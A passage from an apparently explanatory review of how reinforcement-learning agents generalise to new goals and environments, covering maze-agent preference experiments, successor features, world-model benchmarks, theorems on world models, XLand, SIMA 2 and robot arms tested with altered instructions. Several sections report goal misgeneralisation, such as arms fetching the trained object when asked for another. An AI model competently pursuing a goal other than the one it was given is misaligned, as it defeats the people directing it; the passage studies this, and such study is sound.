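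The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's preferences in the remaining quarter. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices therefore follow a fairly stable ranking, even for colours and shapes that they never saw in training. This does not prove that the agents have an internal goal, because a network that moved towards whichever object produced the stronger response in its visual layers could rank objects just as consistently.

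### Dominant, persistent and blocked features

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Some features had much more influence than others. The cross was the strongest, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Shape generally had more influence than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

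The yellow-line agents had mostly appeared to follow colour, so agents do not consistently favour either colour or shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias towards shape in convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. But the yellow-line agents also had convolutional networks, so the type of network cannot fully explain the difference. How each game draws its objects probably matters too.

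Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first target ended up with a much higher value than in agents whose training differed only in that feature. As a result, agents trained on more features pursued a wider range of objects. One likely reason is that the old target was absent from the second-stage mazes, so an agent that would still go to a blue diamond lost no reward for it.

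An agent's existing preference for one feature could also hinder it from learning another. When Brown and Young took an agent trained on a red diamond and trained it on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The preference for red was already enough to lead the agent to the new target, so it had little need to learn about crosses. The training records fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the target changed and then recovered quickly, but in some sequences it did not drop at all, because the new target had a feature that the agent already pursued.

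Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Brown and Young's model draws on the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic model of this kind of learning.

Blocking makes the order of training matter when the two targets share a feature. The agents often valued crosses much less when the cross was in the second target than when it was in the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the targets shared no feature.

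Because of blocking, designers can be misled by good performance after retraining. An agent may reach its new target every time by relying on something it learned earlier, while hardly learning the feature that the new stage was supposed to teach.

### Predicting choices from the training sequence

Brown and Young also devised a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from the list of targets it trained on. The agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method replaces it with just ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. These are the "latent" variables, and simulated training updates them as follows:

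1. The value of an object, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
2. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). If there are two objects, a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Each stage of training adjusts the ten numbers in small steps that increase J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the current target. The function h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and τ sets how much weight this uncertainty has.
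4. The next stage starts from the numbers that the previous one produced.

Brown and Young write v = φ · Sw. The list φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks, and w contains the ten latent numbers. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. It also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, which happened in the experiments.

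For a target without a second object, the size of each update is proportional to (1 − τv) · p(1 − p). The updates therefore shrink to nothing as the target's value approaches 1/τ. If training on one feature does not affect any other, the target's features share the increase in proportion to their learning speeds. For a feature i with learning speed k_i, the total change over a stage is:

change in value of i = (1/τ − v) × k_i / (sum of k over the target's features)

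In this formula, v is the target's value at the start of the stage.

An example shows how this produces all three effects. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose 1/τ is 2, every feature starts at 0, and the learning speed is 1 for red and diamond and 3 for cross.

An agent first trains on a red diamond, whose value has to rise from 0 to 2. The agent learns the values of red and diamond equally fast, so each rises by 1. It then trains on a red cross. Red is already worth 1, so the red cross's value has to rise by only 1 more to reach 2. The agent learns the value of cross three times as fast as that of red, so cross gains 0.75 and red gains 0.25. Diamond stays at 1 because the second target is not a diamond. The table compares this agent with three others.

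| Training (illustrative) | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Cross dominates red in the agent trained only on a red cross. In the agent that trained on the red diamond first, diamond keeps its value, and cross gains only half the value it otherwise would. The last two agents trained on the same objects in opposite orders but ended up with different values.

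Suppose the agent that trained on the red diamond and then the red cross now meets a blue diamond and a blue cross, with blue worth 0. The formula in step 2 predicts that it will reach the diamond first 47% of the time, the cross first 36% of the time and neither 17% of the time. It is more likely to go to the diamond than the cross, even though its latest training rewarded only a cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would choose the blue cross 69% of the time and the blue diamond 15% of the time.

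In the real model, Brown and Young used a computer to adjust 57 of these settings, shared by all 298 agents, until the predictions came as close as possible to the observed choices. The fitted learning speed was 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young tested the method on unseen training sequences by fitting it to three quarters of the sequences and predicting the choices of agents trained on the others. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

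| Method | Error on unseen sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method did much better than one that considers only the latest target, so knowing what an agent was last trained to do is not enough to predict its choices. The order of the stages had clear effects when two targets shared a feature, but it made little difference overall. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

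When the researchers fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, without using its training history, the error was 0.125. This is the lowest error possible for any model that adds up the values of separate features. Latent policy gradients, fitted to the full data, reached 0.151, which leaves room for improvement but covers about nine tenths of the distance from equal guessing to that limit. They also picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. This falls to 79.03% when counting only runs in which the agent reached one of the objects. Both percentages come from the data used to fit the model, so they are weaker evidence of how well it predicts unseen sequences than the errors in the table.

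### From toy mazes to larger systems

The maze experiments show that an agent's earlier training can shape its choices long after its reward has changed, and that a simple model can predict much of this influence. They do not show how strong the influence is in other systems, because Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. They also trained only one agent on each sequence. They argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. If the same is true in the maze experiments, no method that uses only the training sequence can predict every agent correctly.

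The method also requires a list of the features that matter. Brown and Young designed the objects in the maze, so they could list every colour and shape. Nobody has such a list for a system trained on ordinary images or text, and people can easily choose the wrong one, as happened with the yellow-line agents. Their designers were thinking about colour and shape, while many of the agents relied on a single colour grid. Adding up separate features may also fail for goals that depend on combinations, such as delivering a parcel only if someone is there to sign for it.

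Language models are also trained in stages, and experiments have found that later training sometimes preserves and sometimes erodes what a model learned earlier. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, but cites several earlier studies in which further training eroded safety. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that later training on people's preferences rarely changed the opinions a model had learned from example answers, partly because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When the researchers made the values in those answers clearly different, the later training could change the model's opinions.

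## A new goal in an unchanged world

The maze agents could pursue a new target only after more training. An agent that knows what its actions lead to should not need more training, because a new goal changes the reward function R but not the transition function T, so what the agent knows is still correct. Whether it can use that knowledge for the new goal depends on how it stores what it has learned, and on whether training for one goal taught it what its actions do.

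Neuroscientists who study planning also test new goals and new dynamics separately. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes tests that change the rewards in a familiar task and tests that change its map by closing a route or opening a shortcut. Humans and animals generally adapt to both kinds of change without extensive retraining.

### Storing what each policy will collect

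The method of successor features, devised by Barreto and colleagues, begins by writing the reward for a step as a weighted sum:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of features, which are measurements of the step, such as whether the robot delivered a parcel. The list w says how much each feature is worth, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. For a policy π, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect after taking action a in state s:

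ψ_π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

These totals are the successor features, and γ is the discount. Because every step uses the same weights, the expected return follows directly:

Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w

A new goal is then a new list of weights, and the agent can score a policy it already knows without trying it out again.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned two policies for a hospital, one that uses the main corridor and one that uses the back corridor. It stores three totals for each policy: parcels delivered, wheelchairs delivered and units of battery used. The numbers below are illustrative and leave out the discount. The parcel goal has weights of 1, 0 and −0.1, and the wheelchair goal has weights of 0, 1 and −0.1.

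| Policy | Parcels | Wheelchairs | Battery | Score for parcel goal | Score for wheelchair goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Back corridor | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

When the hospital wants wheelchairs instead of parcels, the robot swaps the weights and switches to the back corridor, without needing new experience of the building.

The robot can also mix its policies. In each state, it can compare the scores of every available action under every stored policy and take the best. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored predictions are exact, this does at least as well as any of the stored policies. They also limited how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal:

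shortfall ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × d + ε)

In this formula, φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list, ε is the largest error in the predicted scores, and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has already learned a best policy. The guarantee therefore weakens as the new goal gets further from the old ones, even if the world has not changed. The new goal may need a policy that the agent never learned because no earlier goal needed it.

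In a navigation task with four rooms, Barreto and colleagues changed the values of three kinds of object every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Their agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a different way. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved.

The method works only if the features include whatever the new goal depends on. To deliver parcels only when someone can sign for them, the robot would need a fourth feature for signed deliveries and would have to learn that feature's totals from experience.

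### When a corridor closes

Now suppose the hospital locks a fire door in the back corridor. A robot following the back-corridor policy pushes at the door until it has used its 10 units of battery, and delivers nothing. The policy's true score for the wheelchair goal is −1, but the stored totals still give 2, so the robot keeps choosing the back corridor over the main one, which would score 0.

Changing the weights w cannot correct this, because they set the value of a wheelchair delivery, and that value has not changed. The error is in ψ, which depends on both the policy and the dynamics of the building where the robot learned it. The clearest formal difference between the two kinds of change is that a new goal requires only a new w, because w contains nothing about the dynamics, while a locked door can make the stored totals wrong for every policy that passes through it.

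Relearning the totals can also be slow. An agent usually learns ψ one step at a time, by adding the features of the current step to the prediction for the next state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* examines the consequences in a simulated detour. The agent explores a maze for 10,000 steps and learns a route to a reward. A wall then blocks the route, and the agent repeats a single step from the square beside the wall 40 times. If it updates only the prediction for the square it is standing on, the rest of its stored predictions still lead through the wall. Abdolshah and colleagues partly remedy this by treating the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones, so the agent does not have to start from scratch.

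More recent methods extend the idea from a short list of policies to a continuous range. Forward-backward representations learn from recordings of movement that contain no rewards. One network summarises where the agent is likely to go from a given state and action, another summarises the ways of reaching a state, and together they estimate how much time the agent will spend in that state. When given a reward function, the method calculates which policy to use. This requires no further training, so researchers call it "zero-shot". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) cites experiments in which such policies reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained on each task separately.

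That figure comes from large and varied recordings. When Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data for a small maze, the standard method overestimated the value of actions that were missing and failed to reach either of two targets. A version that lowers its value estimates for such actions reached both.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, tested these agents under varying dynamics. In one experiment, a point moved through mazes with different walls, 30 for training and 20 for testing. In another, a simulated ant walked forward in winds from 16 training directions and 4 new ones. The table gives average scores (higher is better).

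| Method | Familiar mazes | New mazes | Familiar winds | New winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| With a label for each training environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| With dynamics inferred from a short recording | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The standard method did no better than random movement, even in the mazes it had trained in. It could not identify which maze it was in, so it averaged its predictions over all of them, although a route that is open in one maze may be blocked by a wall in another. Labels identifying each maze solved this for familiar mazes but did not help in new ones. The third method, designed by Bobrin and colleagues, first infers the dynamics of a new environment from a short recording of random movement there, without rewards. This recovered much of the lost performance, but it required new data from the new maze,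 whereas a new goal had required only a calculation.

### World models trained on one expert's habits

The robot could switch to wheelchairs because its totals for the back corridor were correct before the door was locked. Training for a single goal may not provide such knowledge, because the agent sees only what pursuing that goal involves. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyGoal* on world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. They trained each model on recordings of an expert performing one task, then used it to plan for a different task with the same dynamics.

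The benchmark has four training tasks and eight new ones. Nam and colleagues checked that each position, angle and action in the new tasks stayed within the range of the training data, so only their combinations were unusual. A model that had learned how the environment works should therefore be able to handle the new tasks.

In the training task Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T, it has to reach one of four corner regions without touching the block. Avoid-T involves only moving through open space, which looks easier, but when the agent is far from the block in the Push-T recordings, the expert nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore fit these recordings by learning that the agent approaches the block, whatever action the model receives as input.

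Nam and colleagues show that this shortcut can have no training error at all. Suppose the expert always takes the action π_E(s) in state s, and the true next state after action a is T(s, a). The following prediction is then correct for every step in the recordings:

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π_E(s))

The action a appears on the left-hand side but not on the right-hand side. If the agent stands to the left of the block, the model predicts a move to the right even when a planner inputs a move to the left. More recordings of the same expert would not reveal the mistake, just as more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not have taught the agent to look for the coin.

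To see whether real models take the shortcut, the researchers held the state fixed, varied the action and measured how much the model's internal response changed. The response changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, such as where it always approaches the block. This fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because a model can respond weakly to an action and still predict its effect correctly.

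The planning tests measure the practical effect. A search program proposes 300 sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each would end, and refines the most promising ones over 30 rounds. The program receives the goal state as an input, so it cannot have learned the wrong goal from the expert. A failure here is therefore a failure of competence revealed by a new goal. The table shows how often planning succeeded. Three columns are for models that work from images, and the last gives the range for three simpler models that receive the true state, such as exact positions and angles.

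| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Models given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 89.3–92.7% |
| Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 99.3–100% |
| Stack-T: place the block on the target, turned the opposite way | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 54.0–70.7% |
| Anti-goal: push the block away from the target | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 76.0–81.3% |
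| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 71.3–74.0% |
| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and place it elsewhere | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7–25.3% |

Two of the three image-based models in the table did far worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T. DriftWorld, which generates images of the future, fell from 43.3% to zero. The exception was the Sensorimotor World Model, whose training includes inferring which action led from one state to the next. This discourages it from discarding information about actions, but its success rate still fell to 32% on Stack-T.

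The models given the true state learned from the same expert yet succeeded almost every time on Avoid-T, which complicates the shortcut explanation. Expert recordings alone therefore do not make failure inevitable. Perception is part of the problem, because familiar positions in a new combination can produce an image unlike any in training, and the model may infer the wrong positions from it.

Tasks that involve contact are harder even with perfect perception. In open space, a move to the left has the same effect almost everywhere, so a model can apply what it learned in one place to another. When the agent touches the block, the effect depends on where it pushes and at what angle. Models given the true state had next-step prediction errors 1.2 to 1.3 times as large on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T. The Stack-T multiples are so large partly because the errors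 on Push-T were tiny, but the drop in planning success shows that the larger errors matter.

A model can predict well on average and still plan badly. LeWorldModel's prediction error was only 42% higher on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but its planning success fell by two thirds. In the training task of moving a cube, some image-based models planned better than all three models given the true state, so how a model organises its information matters as well as how much it has.

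Covering every combination of states and actions would be impractical for a real robot, and Nam and colleagues argue that it may also be unnecessary. If each part of the next state depends on only a few quantities, the training data need to cover only the combinations of those few. For example, the position of a block across the room does not affect what happens when the gripper closes. This helps only if the model has learned which quantities matter, and Nam and colleagues do not claim that expert recordings are enough to teach this.

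### What success across many changes requires

Conversely, two theorems show what an agent must have learned if it succeeds under many changes.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study changes in the environment, which they describe as a set of variables that affect one another. They model each change as an intervention that alters some of the variables, for instance by holding one at a fixed value. They prove that if an agent has low regret across a sufficiently large set of these changes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and is zero if the agent is optimal.

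Suppose, for example, that an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a floor is wet, and the floor is wet with an unknown probability q. An experimenter keeps the floor dry with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, so it is wet with probability (1 − p)q. An optimal agent switches its guess from "wet" to "dry" when the probability of a wet floor falls below one half. If the agent switches at p = 0.375, the experimenter can infer that q is 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By also intervening on other variables, the experimenter can work out which of them affect the floor.

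The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that does not influence the environmental variables on which its score depends. This covers tasks like classification, but not a robot that moves through a building.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so that some changes require a different policy.
- The set of changes includes all the relevant interventions and random mixtures of them, which is far more than any real test would cover.
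- The utility function, which scores the outcomes, is known and stays the same.

The result holds for almost all such environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to balance in very particular ways.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps in a sequence is its depth, n. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its dynamics never change. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

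The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition happens half the time, and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error in the estimated transition probability is at most 0.1. For goals of up to 401 steps, the error is at most 0.05. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment if it can handle long enough sequences.

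The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. Enough well-chosen goals of this kind reveal the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered an accurate model even when the agent failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

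The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such an agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For the agents it covers, the theorem implies that someone with access to the policy could work out the dynamics from it. It does not imply that these agents plan or contain a separate component for predicting the future, so an agent that stores only successor features is not a counterexample.

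This fits the AnyGoal results. Training a model on an expert pursuing one goal does little to teach it the effects of actions the expert never took, and the model does badly when a new goal requires those actions. The theorem implies that an agent with such gaps in its knowledge cannot succeed at a wide range of long tasks, unless the gaps concern events too rare to matter much.

Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a warning light in the hospital is on exactly when a door is locked. A robot that knows this can plan for any goal in the building as it stands. If an electrician disconnects the light, the robot also needs to know whether the light controls the lock or only shows its state. The comparison is suggestive but inexact because the 2024 theorem excludes agents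 whose actions change the environment. The comparison also covers only instructed goals, and does not imply that learned goals carry over more easily than skills do.

### Why an accurate model leaves the goal open

Both theorems are about what an agent must know, given its goal. Richens and Everitt hold the utility function fixed, but they also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the model's variables. A robot that takes parcels to reception could therefore use the same knowledge of the hospital as one that leaves them all at the main entrance.

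Richens and colleagues assume that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives. A robot that went to the main entrance regardless of its instructions would break this assumption, so the theorem would not apply to it, even if it had an accurate model of the building.

They relate their result to two older problems that also involve a policy, a goal and a model of the environment. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem recovers the model from a policy and the goals it was given. Each calculation needs two of the three, so an accurate model alone is not enough to determine what an agent will pursue.

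Even a policy and a perfect model may not be enough to identify the goal. Richens and colleagues note that researchers can fully determine a reward function only if they know the best policy in several environments. In buildings where reception is beside the main entrance, a robot trying to reach reception behaves the same way as one trying to reach the entrance. A separate proof, discussed later, shows that such ambiguous training allows a robot to learn the wrong goal. To tell the two goals apart, observers would have to see the robot in a building where reception is somewhere else. A better model of that building would help the robot reach its destination, whichever goal it had.

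## Agents told to pursue a goal they were never trained on

Designers often supply an agent's goal as an input, such as a written instruction, because an accurate model of the world does not determine the goal. This works only if the agent has learned to follow that input. In 2021, DeepMind researchers trained agents in a simulated world called XLand. These agents could pursue goals they had never received, in places they had never seen. Robot arms that take written instructions did much worse in tests published in 2025. Several of the models controlling them had completed over 90% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but when researchers asked for a different object, the arms usually fetched the one from training.

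### How XLand describes a goal

XLand is a three-dimensional world of ramps, coloured floors and loose objects, with up to three players. Each player sees it in first person, can carry objects, and has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues define each task as a combination of a world (the layout and starting positions), a game (which gives each player a goal) and the other players' policies. No player can see anyone else's goal.

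The physics never changes, so a new world means only a new layout. But for any one player, the other players' behaviour is part of the dynamics, so an unfamiliar opponent is also a new environment.

A goal is a logical formula made of simple statements that are either true or false. Each statement applies one of four relations (near, on, seeing or holding) to players, objects or floors, or denies that the relation holds. A goal can offer several options, and every statement in an option has to be true at the same time. For example:

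(hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, opponent)) or on(black cube, blue floor)

A player satisfies this goal by holding the purple sphere near its opponent, or by getting the black cube onto the blue floor. The formula also defines the reward:

r(s) = max over options [ min over the option's statements φ(s) ]

Here φ(s) is 1 if a statement is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if all of an option's statements are true, and the maximum is 1 if this holds for at least one option. So the agent earns 1 point for each step in which its goal is satisfied. Each run lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. With about 200 possible statements, and three options of three statements each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

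The agent receives the formula at every step, along with an image and a signal from anything it is holding. It does not receive the reward, so it has to work out whether it has reached its goal. One part of its network summarises past observations without access to the goal. Another part encodes the goal and uses it to select the relevant information from that summary. The network also separately estimates the reward from each option. In one run, these estimates at first favoured putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. When a yellow sphere came into view, the estimate for putting the pyramid beside the sphere rose sharply, and the agent did that instead.

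### How the training tasks were chosen

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. The training process therefore tries out each candidate task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a program that acts at random. It keeps the task if three conditions hold:

- The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent usually beats the random program by a set margin, so the task is not beyond it.
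- The random program scores poorly, so luck is not enough.

The thresholds for these conditions also change. Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds, and altered copies of the stronger agents replace the weaker ones. When Stooke and colleagues removed only the task selection, performance fell by about 65%.

The agents were trained in five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for any change in whether their goal was satisfied, which encouraged them to explore by moving objects around. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

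### Where the XLand agents succeeded and failed

The main test contained 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. Each pairing came with seven choices of co-player, making 11,746 tasks. The generator kept all of these tasks out of training. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag. All the test goals use the same relations, colours and shapes as the training goals, so a new goal in XLand is a new combination of familiar parts.

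The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which required satisfying the goal for only one step out of 900. The remaining tasks were impossible even for a human. Most of them required making another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach. A stricter measure compares the agent's score with the best that a pool of trained agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112% of that level, and it reached at least 82% in nine tenths of the tasks. In the handwritten tasks, it satisfied its goal for an average of 585 steps.

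Another experiment tested whether the agent used the formula. In 500 simple games, the researchers replaced the agent's goal partway through, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they wiped when the goal changed. It would have done worse if it had stuck to a target it chose early.

The agent's internal values also record whether its goal is satisfied. Because the agent never receives the reward as an input, it has to work this out by relating the objects it sees to the formula it was given. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, seems not to have represented its coin.

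The failures in the handwritten tasks look like failures of competence. In one task, the agent had to build a ramp to reach a target across a chasm. It fell into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent could not escape. The agent could sometimes make a single ramp by throwing a slab against a ledge and freezing it there, but it failed when it needed several. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it. After half an hour of extra training on this task, it succeeded consistently.

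The main test paired a new goal with a new world, so its scores do not show how much each one lowered the agent's performance.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar video games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a more recent DeepMind agent that faced both kinds of novelty in a less controlled setting. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and plays three-dimensional video games. It sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language and responds with the keyboard and mouse. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments.

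The team tested the agent in these familiar games on held-out tasks that began from saved positions it had not trained on. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never played, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where it faced 50 types of task. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10% in both games. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 types, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tests are hard for newcomers. People who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

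Gemini had learned about Minecraft from other sources, so the game was not entirely new to SIMA 2. The team chose ASKA partly because it only came out in 2024. But general knowledge explains little of the agent's skill. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model underlying SIMA 2 succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and a larger Gemini model in 7.0%.

SIMA 2 can also follow kinds of instructions that were not in its gameplay training. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red house. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. These are demonstrations without success rates, and most involve familiar actions described in new words. They show that the agent can interpret a new description of a goal, which is easier than achieving a new kind of outcome.

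### Robot arms in altered scenes

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore get a high score by memorising what to do in each scene.

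*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the test, including the lighting, the background, the position of the outside camera and the wording of the instruction. The table gives the success rates of six of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Unaltered | New lighting | New background | Moved camera | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 81.5% |
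| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% | 73.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 4.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 26.8% |

Environment generalisation varied greatly with the model and the type of change. OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 5 points when the background changed, but UniVLA lost 91 points when the camera moved. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because its close view of the object changes little when the lighting changes or the outside camera moves. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

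Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. This could mean that the models interpret unfamiliar phrasing well, or that they make little use of the instructions.

### When the instruction changes

Fei and colleagues tested these explanations by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed in the group of tasks about picking up different objects. They report a significant drop only in the group of long tasks, where they think the model depends more on the instruction. A model that can complete a task without an instruction must be getting the goal from the scene, which is the only other source.

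The researchers then asked the arm for a different object already in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the definition of success to match. The success rate fell nearly to zero. In nearly all the recorded runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when asked for butter and, in another scene, the butter when asked for tomato sauce.

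OpenVLA-OFT succeeded over 90% of the time with a new background but almost never with a new goal. Rewording an instruction without changing its goal hardly lowered its success rate, because the model made so little use of the words.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenVLA, π0 and a newer model, π0.5. Their benchmark separates changes to the task, which alter what counts as success, from changes to the environment, which alter the background, lighting and textures. Performance nearly collapsed when the task changed, even when the new task used only elements from training. The effect of changing the environment varied with the model and with how different the new surroundings were.

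They also replaced the instruction with strings of random letters. The arm still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed on empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

These results suggest that the arm had learned to reach a place, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to head for the end of the level. Moving the target object confirms this. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when Zhou and colleagues moved it by more than 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did, so the newer model was better at finding them.

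The dependence on position makes the failure harder to classify. The arm competently fetches an object that nobody asked for, which fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the arm could have fetched the right object. If the tomato sauce is in a spot where the arm has never picked anything up, the arm might have failed to fetch it even if it had used the instruction. A tester could check this by briefly training the arm to pick up objects from that spot and then asking for the sauce again.

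### Why training can make an instruction redundant

Suppose a robot arm works at two tables, one wooden and one white. Each holds a tin of soup and a bottle of sauce, and the arm can be told to "fetch the soup" or "fetch the sauce". In training, the arm is always asked for soup at the wooden table and sauce at the white one. One policy follows the instruction, while another ignores it and chooses the item based on the table's colour.

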